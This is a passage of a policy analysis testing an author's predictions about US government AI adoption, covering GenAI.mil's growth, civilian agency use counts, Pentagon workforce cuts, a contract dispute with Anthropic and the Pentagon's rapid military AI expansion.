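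Agencies don't share what they learn from buying AI, either. Officials at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies told GAO auditors that they were not ready to contribute to a shared government collection of lessons because their agencies' rules did not require them to record any, according to HSToday's *GAO*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that all four agencies change those rules, and all four agreed.

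### Is adoption still slow?

Vaintrob's premise that the government adopts AI slowly is out of date for the Pentagon. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Michael's figures in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That is more than 40 percent of the department's workforce, though he did not say how often they used it. In a memorandum, the White House also directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update its purchasing rules so that it can bring in models from several suppliers sooner, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

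The premise is partly right for civilian agencies. Their reported uses of AI rose by about 1,400 in 2024 and only slightly more, nearly 1,500, in 2025. The 11 small agencies that reported any uses had 60 in total. A count of uses gives a chatbot for drafting emails the same weight as a system that decides benefit claims. These figures cannot show whether the government is catching up with private companies, which were adopting AI quickly over the same period.

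Vaintrob's prediction that agencies would lack expertise looks better. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, without assessing the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. But Vaintrob expected the shortage to come from slow adoption of AI, whereas the Pentagon cut experienced staff while adopting it rapidly.

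So far the government has kept plenty of bargaining power. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute involving limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it was using the company's Claude model. This is some evidence that a government can act against a supplier it relies on, but weak evidence against Vaintrob's critic, who feared that the government would be reluctant to restrict AI, because the company wanted the limits and the government objected to them. The January strategy likewise calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Hegseth's preference for fewer limits probably did not come from dependence, since GenAI.mil was only a month old when he signed the strategy.

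### An early start and a rushed expansion

The Pentagon's policy is closer to the rushed adoption Vaintrob warned about than to the early adoption she proposed, at least for AI used in warfare. She wanted the government to build its capacity for testing before it used AI in high-stakes work. The Pentagon cut its weapons testers, left most of its Responsible AI posts empty and gave a board the power to waive safeguards. Its use of AI for office work is closer to her proposal. An employee who uses GenAI.mil to draft a memo can learn what the model gets wrong with little risk of harm, as long as someone reads the draft.

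The policy was neither late nor forced by a sudden crisis, so it does not fit the usual description of a rushed adoption. Project Maven had been running since 2017, and seven weeks before the war with Iran, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." Roosevelt had created a similar emergency for the Air Corps in 1934, but its chief, Foulois, was able to ground his planes.

This fits poorly with Vaintrob's argument. If early adoption prevents a later rush, the Pentagon should have been the least likely part of the government to rush, because it had the most experience with AI. That experience may instead have made its leaders want more automation, a risk Vaintrob mentioned. This is only one department under one secretary, and a Pentagon with no AI experience might have handled the same orders worse. But Hegseth treated caution as an obstacle despite the department's nine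 years of early use, and the civilian agencies, which started later, have so far expanded their use more gradually.
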